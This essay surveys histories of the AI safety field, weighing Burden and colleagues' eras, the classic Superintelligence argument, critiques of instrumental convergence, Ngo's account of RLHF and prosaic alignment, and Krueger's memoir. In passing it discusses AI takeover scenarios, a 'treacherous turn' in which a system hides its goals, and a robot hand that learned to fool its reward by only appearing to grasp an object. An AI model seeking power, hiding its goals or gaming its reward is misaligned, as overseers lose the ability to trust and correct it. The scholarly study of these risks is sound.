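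Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, but many AI researchers were unimpressed. Garfinkel said in 2018 that many researchers, perhaps most, found the concerns implausible when they came across a summary of them. David Krueger, a deep learning researcher, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that colleagues dismissed the warnings of Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, because they associated him with an older kind of AI. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”* says that Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two leading figures in machine learning, thought the arguments too obviously wrong to be worth a detailed reply, and concludes that "we have no good critics."

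Burden and colleagues become more confident about the book's effects as their chapter goes on. When they describe the end of the second era, they say the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding. In their conclusion, they say progress has exploded "due in no small part" to the book and to deep learning.

The records of one large funder, Open Philanthropy, support the cautious version, because they show it was already interested before *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. They list a 2012 post by Holden Karnofsky on the Singularity Institute, a 2013 meeting with MIRI and a February 2014 conversation with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the funder later paused its inquiries because it had heard of an upcoming conference, though it kept up with major new material such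 as Bostrom's book. It attended the conference, almost certainly the one in Puerto Rico in 2015, and then read the open letter from the Future of Life Institute.

### The classic argument, step by step

Burden and colleagues compress the case for existential risk, up to and including *Superintelligence*, into three steps. They acknowledge that this loses some nuance.

1. AI capabilities will jump suddenly, and the result will be a generally capable, goal-directed superintelligence able to dominate the rest of the world.
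2. Almost any goal it might have would lead to an existential catastrophe, because of instrumental convergence.
3. Building it will therefore lead to catastrophe unless its designers are very careful.

**Sudden progress.** *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) explains that much of the argument depends on a sudden jump in progress. Without one, a single system could hardly get far enough ahead of all the others to take control. People could also learn from weaker systems' failed attempts to deceive them, which would make a "treacherous turn" less likely.

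In February 2018, Paul Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a new technology usually comes first, especially when many people are trying to build it. AI Impacts studied past technologies and found that sudden jumps were rare. Burden and colleagues reply that these objections do not substantially weaken the argument, since catastrophe could also come gradually. In one of Christiano's scenarios, companies and governments hand important work to many AI systems trained on imperfect measures, such as reducing *reported* crime. The systems become more capable and influential, and people lose control without any single moment at which they could have stopped it.

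This is a different argument for a similar conclusion. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed, and that Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts seemed undecided about whether the harm would count as existential. It is also unclear why people would not fix misaligned systems while they were still weak. One reader of Adamczewski's piece replied that an obvious fault can still be hard to fix, and that people may keep using a system that is "aligned enough" for the moment. That reply is plausible, but much less tidy than the reasoning in *Superintelligence*.

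Garfinkel gave the best-known objection to the argument from instrumental convergence in a 2020 interview, which Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. If an aeroplane has *n* windows, each either open or closed, then all but one of the 2ⁿ possible arrangements have at least one window open. Aeroplanes still fly with their windows closed, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Similarly, most possible goals would make an AI dangerous, but that does not show that developers will choose one of them. The reply is that developers can see an open window, whereas a capable system might hide its goals.

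Philosophers later split the claim into parts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three versions:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would actually pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught. Only the last version supports the conclusion about catastrophe, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish it.

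One piece of Thorstad's evidence is weak, though. When asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, the language model GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours for research. This shows that the model could recognize the moral problem, but not what a much more powerful system would do. A system planning a treacherous turn would also refuse.

Researchers have also applied mathematical methods to this question. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems about agents for which keeping options open is usually the best policy. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, used decision theory and found some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But the claim may not predict much, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. It is more informative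 about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. By the chapter's criterion, this work is more rigorous than anything the chapter describes from the second era.

**Catastrophe by default.** The earlier claim was that catastrophe would follow unless designers were very careful. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replaced it with an estimate, giving each of six premises a probability on the assumption that the premises before it were true.

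| Carlsmith's premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build powerful, agentic AI at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% |
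| This will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity | 40% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Burden and colleagues cite this estimate as the most rigorous evaluation to date, but also write that "even slightly misaligned, sufficiently powerful systems would be fatal". Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which would be misaligned, but it is hard to see why it would be fatal. In *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini also write that the dangers of power-seeking follow only "under certain assumptions".

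Other writers stopped relying on misalignment in their arguments. Adamczewski lists risks including misuse, war between great powers and competition that wears away human values. These risks do not depend on a sudden jump, but Adamczewski thought they were rarely existential in scale.

### When the argument changed

The chapter's own references suggest a date later than 2014. The works cited in its discussion of the classic argument date from 2018 to 2021, except for Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence, the AI Impacts project (begun in 2015), and a 2016 essay in which Gwern Branwen defended the view that AI systems will be goal-directed.

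People who took part give a similar date. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel said in 2020 that many people in the community had become more sceptical of the classic arguments over "the past 2-3 years", and he thought Christiano's 2018 post had been influential. In February 2019, Adamczewski wrote about arguments that had "recently" become prominent. The two accounts are not independent, because Adamczewski credits Garfinkel with many of the ideas in the piece.

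Most of the objections were older. Garfinkel mentioned good critiques by Katja Grace and the economist Robin Hanson from more than a decade earlier. Christiano (2014) had already predicted faster growth, lower wages and a future not shaped by human values alone in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, dated 23 August 2014, less than two months after *Superintelligence* came out. A historian who goes by when an idea was first stated could therefore defend 2014 or an earlier year. About 2018 is a better date if the criterion is when the field took the criticism seriously.

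The change was also smaller for some people than for others. Richard Ngo, then a newcomer to the field, listed six separate arguments for working on AI safety in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). An early participant objected that several of them had been around from the start and had just received less emphasis. In the discussion that followed, Ngo suggested three explanations:

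- Newcomers had joined because of the old arguments and then disagreed with them.
- Some of the original authors had changed their minds.
- Readers had misunderstood the original authors, or the authors had stressed some of their beliefs too much.

Ngo doubted that any one of these explained most of the shift, and later decided that several of the six arguments were parts of a single one.

Burden and colleagues see the new arguments as a sign of health. Garfinkel used "justification drift" to describe a community staying interested in a problem while its reasons change, and called it a possible sign of motivated reasoning. Both readings fit the history. Ngo offered a comparison, credited to the researcher Beth Barnes, that makes drift look less suspicious. Someone who worried about nuclear weapons before they existed might have given several different reasons, some of them wrong, and would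 still have been right to worry.

One way to tell whether a field is maturing or drifting is whether people become less confident when a premise weakens. Burden and colleagues mostly do not, since they judge each challenged premise either unnecessary or still plausible. Others did become less confident. Garfinkel grew more sceptical of the classic arguments, though he remained optimistic about AI safety as an area to work in, and Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate is far from treating catastrophe as the default outcome. This loss of confidence is better evidence of a maturing field than the number of new arguments.

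An argument from the second era was still at the centre of debate in 2025, eleven years after that era supposedly ended. That year Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025) traces the book's basic story to essays from 2005 to 2008 and says that most safety researchers now doubt that a single AI will suddenly outstrip everyone. Yudkowsky replied that the argument does not need a fast takeoff. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew the strongest wording but still held that the book's argument depends on a radical break between the first human-level AI and earlier systems. The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps 1% to 40% and expected full automation of AI research to compress three to five years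 of progress into one. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) also treats the matter as open.

### New methods and old venues

The strongest evidence for the scheme comes from experiments. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of tiny simulated worlds in which a learning system can score well while behaving unsafely, for example by causing unwanted side effects. The best algorithms of the time did badly on these tests. Unlike the paperclip example, the simulated worlds let researchers try a remedy, such as penalizing a system for its impact on its surroundings, and see whether it worked.

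Other third-era proposals were harder to test. Iterated amplification is a way to supervise AI on tasks too complex for a person to judge. People split a task into parts that they can check, train systems on the parts and combine the results. If each task splits into five and the splitting goes six levels deep, the bottom level has 5⁶, or 15,625, pieces. Because the pieces multiply so quickly, a further step called distillation trains one system to imitate the combined answer. In another proposal, debate, two language models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Burden and colleagues admit that both methods had less experimental support than most machine-learning techniques.

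The field also grew. Garfinkel guessed in 2018 that fewer than a hundred people worked on technical safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind, and Burden and colleagues wrote of "hundreds", though the two estimates may not count the same people.

The label "academic discipline" is harder to justify. In examining the classic argument, Burden and colleagues cite only one journal article, Bostrom's. The other works are blog posts, forum posts, web pages, a podcast and a report from the Future of Humanity Institute. The chapter's sources for the second era include a journal article, conference papers and a book from Oxford University Press, so the criticism appeared in less academic venues than the work it criticized. Much of the philosophical literature, including the papers by Thorstad and Tarsney, came after the chapter.

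University institutes were not always secure either. The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years. In its closing statement, quoted in *The Misfit Prodigy*, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Speculation remains part of the field, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes AI safety as an academic discipline that includes "speculative theoretical work".

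Burden and colleagues also judge earlier authors by standards that were impossible to meet at the time. They fault the first era for lacking empirical observations, but in 1965 Good had no system on which to test the idea of an intelligence explosion. The absence of experiments reflects the computers of the time more than Good's standards of reasoning. Burden and his co-authors, Clarke and Whittlestone, also include their own work among the advances of the third era, citing a survey by Clarke and a paper by Whittlestone. This resembles the Whig history that Butterfield criticized, although they do stress how many problems remain unsolved. They conclude that the field needs more research, and the evidence that its methods improved supports this better than their low opinion of its early years does.

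### The "modern day" of 2023

Burden and colleagues called their last era "modern day", but parts of their account of it were already out of date when the chapter came out on 23 August 2023. They cite Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which he had raised to more than 10% in May 2022. They also cite the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055, but she had moved that date to about 2040 in August 2022.

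Their view of language models has aged worst. They used the term "foundation models" for large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and discussed GPT-3, the image generator DALL-E and Codex, which then powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Citing a 2022 study, they judged such models "generally not that useful for assisting with practical tasks". ChatGPT had been available for almost nine months when the chapter appeared.

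Two years later it had 700 million weekly users, according to Collier. So many people would be unlikely to keep using a tool that rarely helped them, though the figure does not measure how good the answers were.

Other judgements in the chapter have held up better. Burden and colleagues saw that a single model could do many tasks described in its prompt, and called such models the first to approach "general-purpose" systems. They also expected economic pressure to favour general, goal-directed agents over collections of narrow services. Collier notes that by 2025 every major AI laboratory was openly trying to build systems that can form goals and carry out long-term plans.

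Better models also change what counts as evidence. The empirical safety research in the chapter mostly uses toy worlds and small networks. Researchers can now study systems that hundreds of millions of people use, so a historian who divides the past by empirical rigour has a good reason to end the "modern day" in the early 2020s and start another era.

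## Deep learning as the dividing line

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone treat deep learning as only an interlude between two eras. Other writers treat it as the main dividing line, and define eras by the kind of machine people were building or by the research those machines made possible. They have good reason to, because safety problems depend partly on how a system works. A program that follows written rules fails in different ways from a neural network that has learned from examples. But these writers date the change as far apart as 2000 and 2020.

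### Logic before intuition

Nicky Case's illustrated introduction *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* (2024) divides the history of AI at the year 2000. Before then, AI was "all logic, no intuition". Logic here means step-by-step thinking, such as solving a maths problem, and intuition means recognizing something all at once, such as a cat in a picture. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, but no program could reliably recognize cats. After 2000, machines gained intuition by learning from examples, but their logic was poor.

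Each era brought its own safety problems. A machine without intuition lacks common sense, so it may reach its goal in a logically correct but unwanted way. For example, a robot doctor told to make people happy might flood their brains with pleasant chemicals. Case groups instrumental convergence with these problems. A machine that has learned from data may have picked up people's prejudices, can fail bizarrely in new situations, and is very hard to inspect. The older problems remain in the second era, and Case counts both groups as part of the alignment problem today.

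However, some of Case's own examples fall outside their assigned eras. One logic problem involves a program that had to design a circuit producing a regular clock signal, but instead designed an aerial that picked up signals from nearby computers. The experiment dates from 2002, and the program found its design by artificial evolution, without written rules for building circuits. One example of prejudice is a London medical school's screening program from the 1980s, which took 15 points off applicants whose names did not sound European. Case also notes that researchers described instrumental convergence only in the early 2000s, after the era Case assigns it to had ended.

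The two groups therefore work better as a way of sorting problems than as a history. A reader of *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* similarly objected that the division confuses two kinds of problem with the kinds of AI that people built at different times. The reader would move the boundary to 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, and also doubted that one kind of AI had cleanly replaced the other. The chess program Stockfish still searches through possible moves by explicit rules and uses a small neural network only to judge positions.

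Even the date when machines matched people at recognizing pictures depends on the test. Case gives 2020, using a benchmark on which people score about 96%. The reader pointed to ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. In 2015, a neural network made fewer errors on it than a practised human annotator, who missed the right label 5.1% of the time when allowed five guesses per picture.

The second era's label is also out of date. In 2024 Case illustrated poor logic with image generators that got confused when asked to draw more than three objects. By December 2025 Case had added that newer models could do this, and that AI could solve Olympiad-level maths problems. Case had expected the next fundamental advance to be a merger of logic and intuition, with the biggest risks and rewards. The scheme now needs a third era for machines that have both logic and intuition. Developers built them mainly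 by training networks to reason at length in words, much as Case's reader had expected, and did not need to add the rule-based programs of the first era.

This affects what the scheme implies about early theory. Case thought MIRI seemed to have chosen the wrong approach by working on logic and never on deep learning, but that its work might matter again once networks could reason reliably. By that test, the theory was premature and is now relevant.

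MIRI did not ignore deep learning completely, though. Its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presented a new project based on the assumption that future general AI might have much in common with the machine learning of the day. In the project's research agenda, Taylor and colleagues (2016) required that any solution also work for systems far more capable than existing ones. They ruled out solutions that relied on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

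### The Longterm Wiki's overlapping eras

The Longterm Wiki is a reference site on AI risk, partly written by machine. Its *History of AI Safety* refers to "five distinct eras", but the fifth is a list of key publications. The same page also divides this history into four phases, with different names and slightly different dates.

| Eras | Phases |
|---|---|
| Early Warnings, 1950s–2000 | Philosophical Speculation, 1950s–2000 |
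| The MIRI Era, 2000–2015 | Rationalist Community Formation, 2000–2012 |
| Deep Learning Revolution, 2012–2020 | Academic Legitimacy, 2012–2020 |
| Mainstream Era, 2020 onward | Mainstream Urgency, 2020 onward |

The phases are divided by the field's audience, which shifts from readers of science fiction to policymakers. The eras are defined first by an organization, then by a kind of machine, and then by public standing. Because the criterion changes, the MIRI and deep learning eras overlap from 2012 to 2015.

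The overlap is untidy but describes those years fairly well, because neural networks were improving quickly while the best-known safety organization was working on mathematical theory. A scheme without overlaps would wrongly imply that one stopped when the other started. The reason for ending the MIRI era in 2015 is less clear. The wiki's timeline lists only the founding of OpenAI for that year, and MIRI continued its work afterward.

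The last era, called "mainstream", begins in 2020, but the first theme listed for it is the "ChatGPT moment", which came in late 2022. The wiki also credits ChatGPT with turning AI safety from a niche subject into an urgent one. For 2020, the timeline lists GPT-3 and *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. GPT-3 impressed researchers, but it did not make AI a household topic. An era defined by mainstream attention should therefore start two years later. The 2020 date would suit an era defined by what the machines could do, but that era would need a different name.

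The wiki's facts need checking against other sources. For example, its timeline has Dario Amodei and his sister leaving OpenAI in 2017, although he later led the work on GPT-3 there. Its division into eras still clearly implies that deep learning made the field matter. The page suggests that AI safety might still be a fringe concern if deep learning had failed. It describes the MIRI era's work as "philosophical groundwork", which treats that work as preparation for what came later.

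### The argument for prosaic alignment

Researchers do not have to change their work when the technology changes. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021, asks when AI safety researchers did change theirs. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) describes a "partial paradigm shift" around the time OpenAI was founded, in 2015, and Open Philanthropy entered the field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of practical research problems, was an early step in that shift. Ngo concentrates on Paul Christiano, partly because Christiano wrote publicly about his reasoning and others did not.

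Christiano made the central argument in 2016. He asked what would happen if people built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic AGI". In outline, the argument ran as follows:

1. It is conceivable that methods much like today's will be enough to build AGI.
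2. We would not know how to align such a system.
3. Building it would not necessarily teach us anything that made alignment easier.
4. Researchers should therefore make this case a priority now.

Christiano's argument required only that deep learning might lead to AGI, not that it would. It also answered people who thought it was too early to do useful work because nobody knew enough about what powerful AI would look like. Christiano replied that one possible kind was already available to study.

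MIRI's researchers objected instead that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and thought the best hope was to understand intelligence much more deeply first. Ngo thinks both sides overlooked the possibility of building an AGI by prosaic methods and then using a deep theory of intelligence to align it. The name "prosaic AI alignment" made this possibility easier to overlook, because it was meant to describe the alignment of prosaic AI but can also be read as a prosaic way of doing alignment.

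The belief behind the first step took years to spread. Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long document arguing that existing methods would get most of the way to AGI with huge amounts of computing power, but he never released it. In 2019 Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team that AGI might be about six years off, for similar reasons. Ngo recalls that almost nobody else at DeepMind agreed, except its co-founder Shane Legg. Leike and Amodei also overestimated the speed of progress, since by Ngo's account both expected AGI to exist by now.

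### How RLHF works

Much of Ngo's account is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. With a language model it usually goes like this:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text. They often train it further on good answers written by people, which is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model gives two or more answers to the same request, and people choose the one they like best.
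3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
4. They then adjust the first model by trial and error so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The third step has a standard formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The method appeals to alignment researchers because nobody has managed to write down human values, and it doesn't require anyone to write down what makes an answer good.

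The weakness is that the model learns to score well on the reward model, which only imitates human judgement. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. A more capable system might find better ways to appear to do a task without doing it.

Christiano knew this and did not regard RLHF as a full solution. He planned to follow it with iterated amplification, Geoffrey Irving with debate, and Leike with recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of more capable AI. All three are forms of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too hard for a person to check unaided.

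### Why the line between alignment and capabilities faded

Researchers commonly distinguish alignment work from capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful or useful. RLHF is both kinds of work. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions. After RLHF it tends to answer, which makes it better aligned and much easier to sell.

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained by RLHF, shows how large the effect could be. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo notes that the larger model had undergone supervised fine-tuning, so it was a serious alternative. The researcher Beth Barnes cautioned that the result was probably inflated because the smaller model had been trained to please those same raters.

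Ngo uses the name "pragmatic alignment" for what grew out of this work. It covers people who justified building AI systems, or allying with AI companies, by the good effects they expected, together with a community that hardly ever challenged such arguments. In a reply to readers, Ngo sketched how the meaning of "alignment research" had stretched:

- MIRI, and Christiano before he joined OpenAI, worked directly on the hard parts of the problem.
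- Christiano's RLHF work at OpenAI was supposed to make that kind of research possible later.
- Amodei argued for larger language models partly because they would help with work like Christiano's.

By the last step, training a bigger model counts as alignment research. Ngo gives similar examples from three companies. At OpenAI, several safety-minded researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because they thought being able to look things up would make a model more honest. ChatGPT, which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", descended from that model.

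In 2018 and 2019, the few people working on language at DeepMind were mostly teaching characters in virtual worlds to follow instructions. Irving joined from OpenAI and in 2020 helped start Gopher, the company's first large language model. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which DeepMind presented as alignment research. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said that a real chatbot needed RLHF.

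Anthropic's first paper was about a general language assistant that would be helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers wrote that capable general models now existed, so it was time to tackle alignment directly. Ngo complains that they first had to create the assistant to have something to align.

This account relies partly on Ngo's memories and on two books about the AI companies, so it is better evidence of who did what than of why. Each company enlarged its language models and then added RLHF, which Ngo takes as evidence that talk of safety was often a rationalization. But sincere researchers could have done the same, because RLHF works better on models that understand instructions. Individual roles also differed. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo withdrew one criticism of Amodei after seeing more evidence.

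### Christiano's defence

Before Ngo wrote, Christiano (2023) had defended his 2017–2020 work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He said that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had no interest in the deeper problems that would remain if it worked. He also argued that somebody had to get the simple version working first, because more ambitious methods such as amplification depend on expensive feedback too.

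Christiano also thought that an alignment community that avoided anything useful to AI companies might do no engineering at all, and would then struggle to put its own proposals into practice. But he did not claim that all work on RLHF was alignment research. In his view, researchers still had to show that their work addressed an important failure.

The main criticism of RLHF was that it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that RLHF was not very important to profits at the time, because training on good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that holding back would create an "overhang", a stock of easy improvements that no one had made yet. People would then underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be more abrupt when it came.

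Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, was surprised to see the first reply so soon after ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that this was mostly due to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. He said the difference between two successive versions of GPT-3, only the later of which used RLHF, was real but modest. The two versions may also have differed in other ways.

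Habryka's best evidence was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became hostile and erratic. He took Sydney to be what a company gets from the next-best alternative to RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". If he was right, a chatbot needed RLHF to be a viable product. But he was relying on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Other readers thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use.

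Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer than their tone suggested. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of the total. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, and estimated that such an increase might bring AGI forward by a week or two. Habryka thought this money would speed up AGI more than ordinary investment would, perhaps three to five times as much.

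In a footnote added later, Christiano estimated that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent, or a few days, though he called both figures wild guesses. They cover only his own contribution, whereas Ngo's criticism is of a whole community whose members each thought their own part was small.

The argument about overhangs has held up less well. Ngo points out that it can justify speeding up almost any input to AI progress, as long as one assumes that another input is the bottleneck. When safety researchers have reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public understanding, little is left to slow progress later. Many of them now also take seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly improve its own software without new hardware. If so, using up the hardware overhang early would offer little protection.

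### Replies to Ngo

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, made a scientific case for starting with RLHF. If debate seemed to work, researchers would have to compare it with RLHF to know whether the debate itself had helped or the system had simply benefited from human labels. Marks also thought that progress on alignment would always help sell AI, because many of the faults customers notice are alignment failures.

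But Marks accepted part of the challenge. He said that he was following much the same policy as Christiano and Leike, and would change course if that policy turned out to have made things worse. He was not convinced that it had, because current systems mostly do not cause the havoc they could, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but put most of this down to luck.

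Lukas Finnveden, another reader, asked how the harm compared with the benefits. Ngo could not say, because the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise, and Ngo had come to distrust that kind of reasoning. Ngo was confident that people had reasoned badly, but not that the world was worse off. This uncertainty weakens the account as a story of decline, but the account still supports the narrower claim that "alignment research" stopped being a reliable label for work that reduces risk.

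One reply to Ngo pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of prosaic methods, had praised a follow-up to the first RLHF paper, in which OpenAI trained models to summarize text. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had foreseen that the method would break down under too much optimization pressure, and had measured when it did. Ngo said this made it somewhat more likely that RLHF was "a reasonable bet at the time" that only looks bad in hindsight. Showing that people should have foreseen the bad effects of a decision takes evidence from the time they made it, because later events can only show what the effects were.

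Jan Kulveit, of a research group in Prague, said that in early 2023 his group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them a place to write out intermediate reasoning. The group published none of these ideas because doing so would have advanced capabilities, and it got almost no credit for holding back. A history of what the AI companies built will miss such decisions, and so may make the prosaic turn look more complete than it was.

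### AlexNet, the 2016 argument and GPT-3

AlexNet is the best boundary for a historian who divides the eras by what machines could do. It showed publicly that a deep network could beat older methods at a hard task, and the later systems in this history build on that success. But it changed little in AI safety at first. MIRI turned to mathematical research the following year, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the year after that. David Krueger found that some deep learning researchers still treated safety as a worry about an older kind of AI.

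Dividing the history at deep learning makes earlier theory look premature, because the people who wrote it did not yet know what kind of machine they would have to align. But in 2015 Nate Soares said MIRI's researchers were guided by asking what they would be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". A problem that nobody can solve for an idealized agent will probably not get easier in a neural network, so the theory was premature only if it was meant to give engineers a design.

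For a history of ideas, 2016 is a suitable dividing line. That year, Christiano gave even people who doubted that ordinary machine learning would lead to AGI a reason to study it, and MIRI began its own machine-learning project. The drawback of this date is that an argument can be available for years before many people act on it.

This dating implies that the earlier theorists were wrong about how AGI would be built, or at least that they bet on one route when another was open. A theory meant for building a safe AGI from first principles is little use if someone else builds an AGI by scaling up a network. The theory would still be needed if MIRI was right that prosaic AGI cannot be aligned without a deeper understanding of intelligence, and Christiano's argument does not rule that out.

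2020 is the strongest date for a change in what most researchers did. With GPT-3, they had a general system to experiment on. DeepMind started Gopher that year, Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, began with a language assistant. The prosaic turn also falls in 2020 and 2021 in a table of 323 events in the field's history. Ngo's examples come from only three companies, but these companies employed many of the researchers and built the models that others went on to study.

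GPT-3 also fit the older theory of agents least well of the three, because it got its abilities by imitating human text and did not much resemble an agent pursuing a fixed goal. Someone who ended the history there could fairly conclude that the theory had described the wrong kind of machine. But the theory's questions about goals became relevant again when companies added reinforcement learning and went on to build systems that plan and act for themselves.

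Ngo now favours agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, as a way to align AGI built from neural networks. Marks doubts that such fields are as healthy as Ngo believes, and wants researchers to show that their work is useful in practice. Theorists could answer that doubt by predicting some behaviour of a trained network before anyone has tested for it. Ngo thinks several of them are making very important progress, but admits that his intuitions about this are hard to convey.

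## Eras by standing among AI researchers and by the field's name

Deep learning gave safety researchers real systems to study, but it did not by itself make other AI researchers worry about human extinction. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, divides the field's past by how other AI researchers reacted to that worry. The first three parts of his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), reach 2022. He promised a last part on the 2023 Statement on AI Risk (a public declaration he says he initiated) and the years since.

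In late 2012 Krueger took an online course on neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had just built AlexNet. Within an afternoon he went from expecting human-level AI in a century or more to expecting it in a couple of decades. In *Diary of a Doomer*, part 1, he recalls that when he arrived in Montreal as a master's student in 2013, he thought the experts might look forward to AI replacing humanity, might have good reasons not to worry about extinction, or might not have thought about it, which turned out to be true of most of them.

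| Years | How other AI researchers reacted, in Krueger's account |
|---|---|
| 2013 to mid-2014 | Most had never considered the risk of extinction |
| From mid-2014 | *Superintelligence* annoyed them, and they mocked the concern |
| From 2016 | They accepted AI safety as a topic but showed little interest in extinction |
| From 2020 | They took up alignment because it made language models useful |
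| 2021 and 2022 | A growing number began to fear extinction themselves |

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, at first thought the concern came from people reading too much science fiction. By about 2016, he thought it was good for a few people to study the problem, though he considered other problems more pressing. Part 2 of *Diary of a Doomer* calls this period the "Respectful Response" era. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out and a top machine learning conference held its first workshop on the subject. Krueger would tell strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and they would say "That's cool" and describe their own research. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult and politely changing the subject.

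Language models then gave these researchers a practical reason to care about alignment. Getting GPT-3 to do things it was capable of took special skill, so alignment became an ordinary technical problem. According to Krueger, researchers usually thought the problem was real but did not threaten humanity's existence. Professors with as much experience as Krueger did not start asking him what to do about the risk of extinction until 2021, and they asked more often in 2022.

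Krueger applies one criterion more consistently than Rice and Naik do. His boundaries all mark changes in what other AI researchers said to him, and events such as the publication of *Superintelligence* matter because they changed what researchers said. The criterion also determines what counts as prehistory. Krueger believes he was the second person, after Owain Evans, to enter AI largely out of worry about extinction. The claim makes most sense if "AI" means machine learning at universities, since people at SIAI had been working on catastrophic risk from AI for years.

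A reader could easily conclude that sceptics come round in the end, so people who give early warnings should keep arguing. Krueger is more cautious about how steady the progress has been. In 2016 he thought the concern was going mainstream, but most researchers still did not want to discuss it.

### What one participant can establish

A memoir is good evidence of what people said to its author, especially when the author kept a record. Krueger reproduces an email he sent to his research group after the Future of Life Institute's first big open letter, in a discussion that ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. In it, he was already arguing for a "radical refocusing of research". Looking back, Krueger says virtually everyone he talked to about the risk mocked him, but in the email he wrote that its study was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". Perhaps he wrote that to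 persuade his colleagues, but the hostile era may still have been less uniform than he remembers.

Krueger's dates are not always reliable. Part 1 implied that Stuart Russell began to speak publicly about the danger only after *Superintelligence* came out. Part 2 corrected this, citing a panel at a 2013 conference. In testimony to Canadian members of parliament, Krueger placed the release of ChatGPT in 2023, though it came out in November 2022. He has said that he was writing a blog post every day and tried to finish each in an hour or two. The errors are small, but some of his eras last only a year or two, so an error of one year could remove an era.

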